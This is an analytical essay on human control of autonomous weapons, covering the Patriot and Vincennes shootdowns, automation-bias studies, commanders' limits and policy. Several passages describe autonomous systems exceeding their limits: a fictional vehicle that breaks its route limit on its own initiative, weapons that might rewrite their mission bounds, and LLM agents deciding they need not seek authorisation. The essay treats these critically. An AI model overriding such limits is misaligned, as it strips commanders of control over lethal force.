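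In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) dates the loss to 22 March, or early on 23 March local time, while Scharre gives the 24th. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles partly by how they flew and partly by their failure to answer an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were broad enough to cover models from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, sent an identification query, got no answer and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

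The Tornado's failure to reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but the computer's criteria already took a missing reply into account, so the crew learned almost nothing new from it. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

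The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The British inquiry put the time they had to decide at about a minute, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The inquiry thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

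Accounts of the second shootdown, which killed the F/A-18 pilot Nathan White on 2 April, differ on whether anyone decided to fire. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile, each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

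Hawley and Scharre both say that an order to ready the launchers triggered an unintended automatic launch against a false track. According to Hawley, the interceptor then switched on its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18.

If Central Command is right, people approved a false identification, and better information might have saved White. If Hawley is right, nobody chose to fire, and the remedy would have been a control panel that prevented an officer from launching a missile by accident. Either way, agreement between several stations was weak evidence, because they all relied on similar equipment. In a reporter's account in the AI Incident Database, operators at a Patriot command post had no reason to doubt the spurious missiles on their screens until a technician from the manufacturer, who did have reason, ran in shouting at them not to shoot.

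The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, explains why such doubt was justified. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would have been false. A crew that knew only that the software was right 99.99 per cent of the time would have trusted any particular alarm far too much. Two of the eleven actual American engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft.

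### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units launched nothing more in that campaign. No more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, lists further changes: satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that classified and matched tracks better. The Army also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications.

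These changes did not solve the problem. Hawley reports that when the Army tested new Patriot software with soldiers in 2006, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft "all-too-frequent[ly]", often under conditions similar to those in Iraq. In a later test, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, found that the system had become too complex for its operators' abilities and training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they had mastered this one.

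### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, while a sailor responsible for tactical information kept reporting that it was descending towards the ship.

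The error began early in the flight, when an operator picked up a single military identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Flight 655 itself was sending a signal of a type that civilian aircraft use. The operator had left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic, while the airliner moved away, so the military signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground there. The crew never received that signal again, but they kept the label "F-14". One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

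The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Medical experts called the false reports of a descent "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress may reject data that conflict with what they expect. The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He passed the reports on without checking, and later explained that he had no reason to doubt men he knew to be reliable.

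Seven minutes passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for about four of them, but he was mostly occupied with the gunboats and effectively had less than a minute to decide. His superiors disagreed about how much the false report of a descent had mattered. The commander of Central Command thought that the last report might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its actual altitude. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he had been told.

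The crew of the Vincennes made the mistake of believing one another over the machine, though people often cite the case as one of excessive trust in a machine. Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who lacked information that would have contradicted the computer, they had accurate data on several consoles, but the person best placed to use it did not look. Giving a supervisor accurate data is therefore not enough if she has already made up her mind or is busy with something else.

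A similar failure happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The U.S. Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had rejoined the group only three days before the shooting. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) also mentions a long pattern of equipment failures.

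Blaming crews can hide mistakes that other people made years before. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and Patriot cases partly to the way armed forces buy and develop software. It also describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley, writing about the Patriot, similarly complains that by the time soldiers try out a new system, it is usually too late and too expensive to redesign it around what they can actually do.

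### Bias, boredom and lost skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite having better evidence. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because there was no alert from the machine. Launching at the Tornado resembles an error of commission, although the crew had so little other evidence that trusting the computer was not obviously foolish.

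Loss of vigilance is a separate problem that affects even people who do not trust the machine. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. An air-defence operator may wait far longer for something to happen. The general who asked Hawley to investigate the Patriot shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

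Operators also lose skills when a machine does their work for them. They become slower to notice an abnormal situation and take over, and they get little practice at the rare, difficult cases in which they are needed. A 2003 Army briefing described some air-defence skills as "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

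More reliable machines can make supervision worse. If a weapon fails once a week, its crew will expect failures and recognise them, but if it fails once in five years, most operators will never have seen one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how well people monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. They detected about 82 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent when it stayed constant.

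### Experiments with students and the public

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew most. Whether participants changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make an operator more prone to automation bias than no course at all, though soldiers who train on one system for months may behave differently.

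*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes a task in which participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, had to remember which was which, and decided whether to fire a simulated drone's missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Random advice is much worse than any army would accept, so these figures do not predict how often a real operator would go wrong. But they show that people can give up a correct judgement for no good reason, even when they know that a life is at stake in the scenario.

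*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students monitoring the instruments without it.

How well people catch an automated system's mistakes also depends on the kind of help it gives them. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched targets to weapons with automated help. Reliable automation made them faster. But when a usually reliable system made a mistake, their accuracy fell more if the system recommended decisions than if it only organised information. Someone who receives a ranked list of targets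 may therefore be worse at catching the system's mistakes than someone who receives the same data unranked.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, a sample separate from Horowitz and Kahn's, about six military uses of AI. Support fell as automation increased and was lowest in every country for fully autonomous lethal force. The public evidently wants people to remain in control of killing, but the survey did not measure how well people would exercise that control.

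### Tests with military personnel

The Patriot tests are the most realistic evidence here, because soldiers operated the actual system, but Hawley gives no error rate for them. He explains that the tests might not have produced a reliable one because the Army treated the soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires. The crews were also undertrained, so the Army could not tell whether poor performance came from the system's design or from the lack of training.

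*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) provides better measurements. In the study, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, the operators did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well.

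None of these experiments tested agents based on large language models, which can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that such agents would make human judgement ineffectual in the parts of targeting where they are used. An agent might choose which sensors to consult, reconcile a drone video with a patrol report that seems to contradict it, and give the officer one coherent account. The officer would then be judging the agent's interpretation of the situation. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but researchers could test it by hiding errors at different stages of the analysis and counting how many the officers caught.

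### When human control adds errors

People also attack the wrong targets when automation plays no part. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 mistakenly shot down three American F-15s, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. All the crew members survived. The Vincennes case can also be used to argue for more automation, since software that blocked firing at a climbing aircraft would have spared Flight 655. But the ship's crew would have needed a way to override that rule, because an attacking aircraft can climb too.

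Human control is worse for some tasks. The Patriots in Iraq engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks such engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to control directly. An operator who distrusted the system during a mass attack could be overwhelmed, and people on the ground would die because she delayed correct shots.

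Research on AI assistance in general supports part of this argument. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining them tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. If that holds for weapons, a human check would help most on tasks that machines do badly, such as judging whether a group of armed men is surrendering, and least on tasks they do well, such as tracking a ballistic missile.

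However, an average can hide the error that matters most. Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them wrong, and an operator stops half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. She prevents 10 wrong attacks but blocks 49 correct ones. If all errors count equally, she has made things worse. This trade-off may be excellent for a radar-hunting munition, but with a gun that defends a ship, 49 missiles might get through.

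An operator who can only veto attacks cannot add a wrong attack to those the weapon would have made, but one who also identifies targets can, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A veto can also do harm indirectly, if commanders use a less reliable weapon near civilians because they expect the operator to catch its mistakes.

### What comparison would settle the question?

For each task, testers would have to run the same cases with people alone, with the machine alone, with a person approving each attack, and with a person who can only veto. They would have to know the true identity of every target and record wrong attacks, missed threats and delays separately. The people should be trained crews working normal shifts. Errors should be about as rare as in service, because crews will be on guard if half the alarms in a test are false.

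Such a comparison would need a very large number of cases. If testers see no wrong attack in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a crew and its weapon would attack fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 trials without a wrong attack. Simulators could run that many trials of the software alone, but could hardly do so with tired human crews. A smaller study could insert extra errors and measure how often people catch them, but this would make the crews more suspicious than they would be in a war.

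Public data do not allow this comparison for the weapons discussed here. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot and the findings of the Army's inquiries are classified. The most important missing figure is how often crews rightly refused to fire when the system was wrong. Without it, it is unclear whether the two shootdowns of 2003 were the only false alarms or the two that people failed to catch out of, say, fifty. Hawley says that psychologists are good at predicting what kinds of errors will happen with a given design, but very poor at predicting how many.

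### Measures against poor supervision

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. They also found that two people working together were as likely to make either kind of error as one person working alone. This suggests that armies may not make an approval safer by requiring a second signature.

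Letting trainees experience failures seems more promising than telling them about failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated industrial plant with the help of an automated adviser. Those who had seen it make mistakes during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though not always thoroughly enough. Patriot crews have had some training of this kind since 2003, but the Army has not published a measurement of its effect.

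Making people answer for their decisions may also help them make better ones. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others. Responsibility, the first of Japan's purposes, can therefore support the second, the correction of errors, if operators expect superiors to ask how carefully they checked. Operators who expect to be asked only how fast they reacted have an incentive to approve whatever appears on the screen.

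Better displays can help an operator decide when to be suspicious of an automated system. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who used an automated system that advised them on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated estimate of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and more often reversed a response that was not working. A weapon could display its confidence in the same way, but this would help only if the estimate were trustworthy.

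After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended examining a way to show on the ship's main display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The secretary of defense promised changes to displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. An arrow on the display might well have shown everyone that the reports of a descending aircraft were false, but this is a guess about one accident, and nobody has measured how many others the change prevented.

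There is less evidence that more time helps. In the Tornado case, waiting would probably have produced new information, because the aircraft was about to change course. On the Vincennes, the officer already had several minutes to read the altitude in front of him, which takes a second or two. Extra time is useful if the operator can learn something in that time. Planners can often provide it more easily by moving a weapon or routing friendly aircraft away from it than by speeding up the operator.

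Reducing the number of systems per operator has a clearer measured benefit, at least for the task that Cummings and Guerlain studied. Their results suggest that performance drops sharply once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. An army could use that threshold to decide how many drones one person should supervise, but it could not assume that an operator can handle as many drones as the Navy operators handled missiles, because they were redirecting missiles to targets that somebody else had identified. An operator who also had to check whether each target was a troop carrier or a bus would reach the limit with far fewer weapons.

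## How do commanders get an autonomous weapon to act as they intend?

Commanders get an autonomous weapon to act as they intend mainly by deciding beforehand whether to use it and what limits to give it. An operator who is watching too many weapons, or has lost contact with them, can do little to make them follow a plan. Japan considers keeping weapons to their commander's intentions the most important purpose of human involvement, and commanders have both military and legal reasons to agree.

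Suppose a commander has to stop a column of enemy tanks from reaching a bridge before morning, and her own infantry will cross the bridge afterwards. If she cannot predict what an autonomous weapon will do, she cannot tell the infantry when it is safe to advance. The weapon may use up its missiles on decoys and farm machinery while the tanks drive past, or block the bridge with burning wreckage. The law also requires her to predict what the weapon will do, because she cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate if she has no idea what it will hit. She needs to know what kinds of object the weapon might attack, how many, where and when, but not which tank it will hit first.

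### Setting limits before launch

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), US Army lawyer Matthew Miller imagines a weapon that finds tanks and destroys them with guided missiles. In his example, the weapon mistook civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often in tests than a person would.

The commander first learns how the weapon performs from those tests, which cover only the conditions that the testers tried. If they drove tanks and lorries past the sensor in a dry desert, she knows little about how it will perform on a wet road full of tractors. The enemy will also try to fool the weapon, perhaps by covering tanks with tarpaulins or putting out decoys. Since 2012 Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has called for weapons that work in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries". Testers therefore need colleagues to play the enemy, as well as plenty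 of harmless objects. Even if the weapon made no mistakes, they would have to show it about 1,200 civilian vehicles to be 95 per cent confident that it misidentifies fewer than one in 400.

The results then have to reach the commander in a form she can use. Reading in the manual that the weapon is 99.75 per cent accurate is less helpful to her than reading that it confuses milk tankers with military fuel trucks in heavy rain. If she knows about that error, she can check the forecast and find out whether there is a dairy nearby.

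If the design allows it, the commander can also adjust the target profile. A profile that requires both the shape of a tank and the heat of a running engine will match fewer civilian vehicles, but it will miss tanks with cold engines. A looser profile has the opposite effect, so the choice depends on how many civilians are nearby and how much harm a missed tank could do.

Matthew Miller's commander then confines the weapon to stretches of road far from towns, at hours when there is little civilian traffic, and sets up roadblocks to keep other vehicles out. Because she can rely on the weapon to stay on the road, she can send her attack helicopters to support the infantry in the towns, where pilots have to tell enemy fighters from civilians. If she wants to use the weapon closer to a town, she can mark hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts as places it must not fire on. If that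 is still not enough, a person has to supervise the weapon or approve its targets.

The commander must also decide what the weapon should do if jamming cuts it off from its supervisor. If the attack would be lawful without supervision, she can tell it to continue. Otherwise, it must stop attacking. If the weapon cannot take such an instruction, Miller thinks the commander should plan as though nobody will be supervising it.

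The commander can cap the number of attacks and also set rules for when the weapon must request authorisation again. It might have to do so if it found more vehicles than the planners expected, if a target match was only just good enough, or if its time had run out. If nobody answers, the default should usually be to hold fire, to protect civilians.

These limits depend on the weapon not being able to change its own mission. It is useful for software to pick its own route around a hill, but if it searches a wider area, stays longer or accepts weaker matches because it has found no target, it could undo the commander's decisions. Designers therefore have to keep the limits in a part of the system that the planning software can't rewrite, and an army that lets a weapon learn has to make sure that learning doesn't loosen them.

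### How much does a smaller area help?

The numbers in this example are invented. A weapon searches 100 square kilometres with 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and its sensor examines each of these 400 vehicles once. Its false-match rate, the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly matches to the target profile, is 0.25 per cent, so the expected number of wrong matches is 400 × 0.0025 = 1.

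The actual number of wrong matches may be higher or lower than one. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong match is 0.9975⁴⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 63 per cent. If the commander halves the area, the sensor examines only 200 vehicles. The expected number of wrong matches then falls to 0.5, and the chance of at least one falls to about 39 per cent. The chance falls by less than half because some of the wrong matches she prevents would have been the second or third on the same mission.

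| Limits | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 400 | 1 | 63% |
| 50 km² | 200 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 10 km² | 40 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 km² at night, with a quarter of the traffic | 100 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 100 km², but another 200 vehicles drive in during the search | 600 | 1.5 | 78% |

A weapon that correctly identifies 99.75 per cent of civilian vehicles is still more likely than not to misidentify at least one over the full area. To bring that chance below 1 per cent just by shrinking the area, the commander would have to confine the weapon to one square kilometre containing four civilian vehicles.

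This matters militarily because better intelligence can make the weapon's matches more reliable without any change to the weapon. In the same example, suppose that there are also two enemy tanks in the area and that the weapon recognises each with a probability of 90 per cent. Over many such missions, it would make 1.8 correct matches for every wrong one, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. If scouts reported that both tanks were in the northern half and the commander searched only there, just over a fifth would be wrong.

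The calculation assumes that misidentifying one vehicle does not make the weapon more likely to misidentify the next. But errors may cluster, because vehicles of the same model look alike and all the vehicles are seen in the same weather. Suppose that the weapon makes no mistakes on 39 days out of 40, but that low winter sun on the fortieth makes it misidentify 10 per cent of civilian vehicles. The average error rate is still 0.25 per cent, and the average number of wrong matches per mission is still one. But the chance of at least one on a randomly chosen day falls to 2.5 per cent, and on the bad day there are about 40 wrong matches.

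Halving the area would then leave the chance of trouble almost unchanged, though it would reduce the total on a bad day from 40 to 20. A cap of two attacks, or a rule that the weapon must stop and ask if it finds more targets than expected, would help far more. To choose the right limit, the commander needs to know the conditions in which the errors occurred, not just their average rate.

### Controlling effects instead of every act

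A commander can control a weapon's effects without controlling its every act, which would mean deciding on each target. She decides which results are acceptable and sets limits that prevent other results or make them very unlikely. For example, she might allow at most two strikes, only in one valley and only before six o'clock, without knowing which tanks the weapon will find.

Armies have always worked largely in this way, since no general approves every shot her soldiers fire. Air-defence crews, for instance, operate under one of three standing orders, according to Blaze Media's opinion column *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026). Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may also fire at anything they have positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have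 not positively identified as friendly. The column proposes the same system for autonomous weapons. A weapon hunting warships in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian traffic, might operate under one of the looser orders, while in the centre of Tehran a person would have to authorise each attack.

These orders sensibly match freedom of action to the surroundings, but they depend on the recipient's ability to identify a target. For an autonomous weapon, "positively identified as hostile" means only that the sensor data matched the profile closely enough. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado obeyed its rules, but the identification was wrong.

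Control over effects is therefore much firmer for some effects than for others. If the navigation and the timer work, the commander can be nearly certain that the weapon will not strike outside the valley or after six. She can be certain of the number of strikes because she decides how many missiles it carries. But whether it hits a tank or a tractor inside the valley is a matter of probability, and her limits mainly affect how many tractors are there. Control over effects may be all she needs in an empty valley, but on a road that soldiers share with civilians, it leaves the most important effect, who is hit, to chance unless somebody checks the target.

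### How much can a commander leave to the machine?

Matthew Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. A commander already has a legal duty to prevent and investigate violations by her forces, even though she doesn't direct each attack. Under Miller's definition, she must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain it to her troops, limit at least where and when it operates, and find out why it did something unexpected. In difficult surroundings she may need more control, including live supervision.

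The definition has the advantage of requiring more control where there is more danger, but it is less convincing about unexpected failures. Miller accepts that a commander is not liable for a truly unforeseeable error, but he thinks a given weapon can make such an error only once, because afterwards she has been warned. That may be true of a bomb with a faulty guidance unit, but a neural network can fail in many unrelated ways. Learning that it once mistook a wet bus for a troop carrier would not warn her that it might mistake a tractor with a raised shovel for a gun. If knowing that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes is enough of a warning, she already had that warning before the first launch.

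Miller's investigations would also depend on software that can show people the basis for its decisions. He writes that if investigators could not find out why the weapon had gone wrong, commanders would probably have to severely restrict its use or give it up.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how commanders could properly make their decisions in advance when a weapon will act too fast for them, or so slowly that their attention would wander. The proposal is based on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", a commander would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody is in contact with it. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, using simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person can follow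 each decision.

The document would describe the system and the conditions in which it works, the missions the commander has authorised, and her goals and attitude to risk. It would also list who is responsible for which functions and what records the system must keep. Devitt wants it to cover what the system will do and what it will refrain from doing, and she argues that a commander who signs it on the basis of incomplete or misleading information has not really made the decision. The document would also help investigators, because it would record what the commander knew and wanted before anything went wrong.

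Devitt herself reports the best evidence against the idea. Research on advance care directives has often failed to link them to outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in depth. She replies that people can limit what a machine does, and that it will not depart from what was agreed. This ensures that the system will follow the directive, but the directive may still not fit the situation. Anticipating situations is also harder on a battlefield than in a hospital, because the enemy will deliberately create ones that the planners did not foresee.

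Both proposals centre on one commander, but in practice nobody plans an attack alone. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues that control is spread over the whole targeting process, in which different people set the aims, study the targets, choose the weapons, estimate civilian harm and carry out the mission. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates in her orders may never see the target. The attack may still result from days of human judgement, even if she seems to have little control judging by her actions alone. The same could be true of an autonomous weapon, so human control over it should not be judged only by what happens when somebody activates it.

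This is hard to dispute as a description of how modern forces work, but it is less reassuring as a standard, because control spread over many people can fail without any of them noticing. In the case of the school in Minab, the planners may never have seen the analyst's note that the site had changed. An army that relies on distributed control therefore has to make somebody responsible for checking that their work fits together.

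A more ambitious proposal is for the commander to tell the machine what she wants and let it work out how to do it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter that shares its main title with Devitt's, base this on mission command, a tradition that goes back to the Prussian army. Under it, a leader explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she accepts, and subordinates use their initiative within those bounds. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct control over autonomous systems sacrifices the speed that makes them useful, and fails when the enemy jams the communications link.

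They illustrate the idea with a fictional unmanned vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey, the vehicle must notify her with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's report does not get through, so it takes the detour on its own initiative. The commander approves the decision when she hears of it, and the soldier survives.

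Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as a success for mission command, but it is also the best reason to be wary of applying their idea to weapons. The vehicle exceeded a limit because doing so seemed to serve the commander's wider purpose. A weapon that reasoned the same way might search beyond its area because the tanks had moved, when nobody could stop it. Hepworth and colleagues want to shape the machine's decisions with constraints and preferences that reflect the commander's own legal and ethical limits, rather than try to predict everything it will do, which they think may be impossible. That may be enough for an ambulance, but a commander has to estimate civilian harm before she launches a weapon, and she cannot do that if the weapon may decide to exceed its limits.

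They also make meaningful human control look more rigid than it has to be by defining it as direct oversight with the power to intervene. Matthew Miller's version allows a weapon to operate out of contact if its limits are strict enough. The real disagreement is whether a machine may ever override a limit for the sake of the mission.

### American and Japanese policy

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American officials have deliberately left the standard flexible because the right level depends on the weapon, the mission and the particular function. A system that defends against drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition that circles over a city.

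The directive is also meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists reported when the first version appeared in 2012. It lists human error, malfunctions, lost communications, software errors and cyberattacks among the causes. Testing mainly reduces the probability of such failures, while limits on area, time and number mainly reduce the consequences. The directive requires realistic testing and legal review, and weapons must be designed to keep each engagement within a time frame and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon cannot do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

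The Lieber Institute's article goes further and interprets the directive as requiring that people be able to override a weapon when necessary. This is doubtful as a general rule, because the directive's definition of autonomous weapons, which Devitt quotes, includes weapons that operators can override but is not limited to them. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore comply if its limits left enough room for human judgement beforehand.

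The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 without changing its core, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue another update and ordered a review every year after that, so that the rules keep up with AI while respecting the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

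NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, and that Bloomberg obtained a copy. According to the document, systems in which a human initiates actions will give way to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

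Some evidence suggests that development teams do not always follow the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The survey covered officials working on ten military AI projects, from weapons to surveillance tools. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, and without monitoring a commander can hardly know a weapon's limits. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample is small compared with the more than 300 AI projects under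 way.

Japan published guidelines for research and development of AI-equipped defence systems in June 2025. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), officials first classify a system as high-risk if the AI's output affects functions with destructive capabilities, and as low-risk if it does not. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, which excludes anything that would break international law and any fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. A technical review then covers matters such as safety, reliability, human accountability and whether operators will properly understand the system. Low-risk systems need only a self-assessment.

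The Japanese guidelines apply earlier than the American directive's limits on engagements, since they can stop a project before a weapon exists. But because they cover research and development, they do not specify how large an area or how long a search a commander should allow. They also leave open what counts as affecting a destructive function. Software that aims a gun clearly does, but it is less clear how officials would classify software that only decides which reports an officer reads before she chooses a target.

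### When AI agents interpret the order

Davidovic discusses software of that kind, namely agents based on large language models. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents to give commanders faster access to information while keeping human judgement at the centre of targeting. Davidovic doubts that the network can do both, because the qualities that make agents useful also move decisions from people to software.

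Her most relevant concern here is how an agent interprets the commander's intention. An agent told to "maintain air superiority over sector 7" breaks that purpose down into smaller goals, such as watching certain routes or preparing to intercept aircraft. When a new radar track appears, it reorders those goals without waiting for a person. At each step it has to interpret what the commander wanted, and its memory of earlier events affects that interpretation. The same order in what looks like the same situation may therefore lead to different actions on different days. People reviewing the result may be unable to tell whether the agent made a mistake or acted on information they did not have.

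Agents could also weaken the rules on when a system must return for authorisation. In an older system, a programmer specifies when the software must ask, for example when its confidence falls below 90 per cent. An agent can instead consult another sensor, compare the case with earlier ones and decide that it no longer needs to ask. Even if engineers write rules for when it must ask, a language model may be interpreting those rules.

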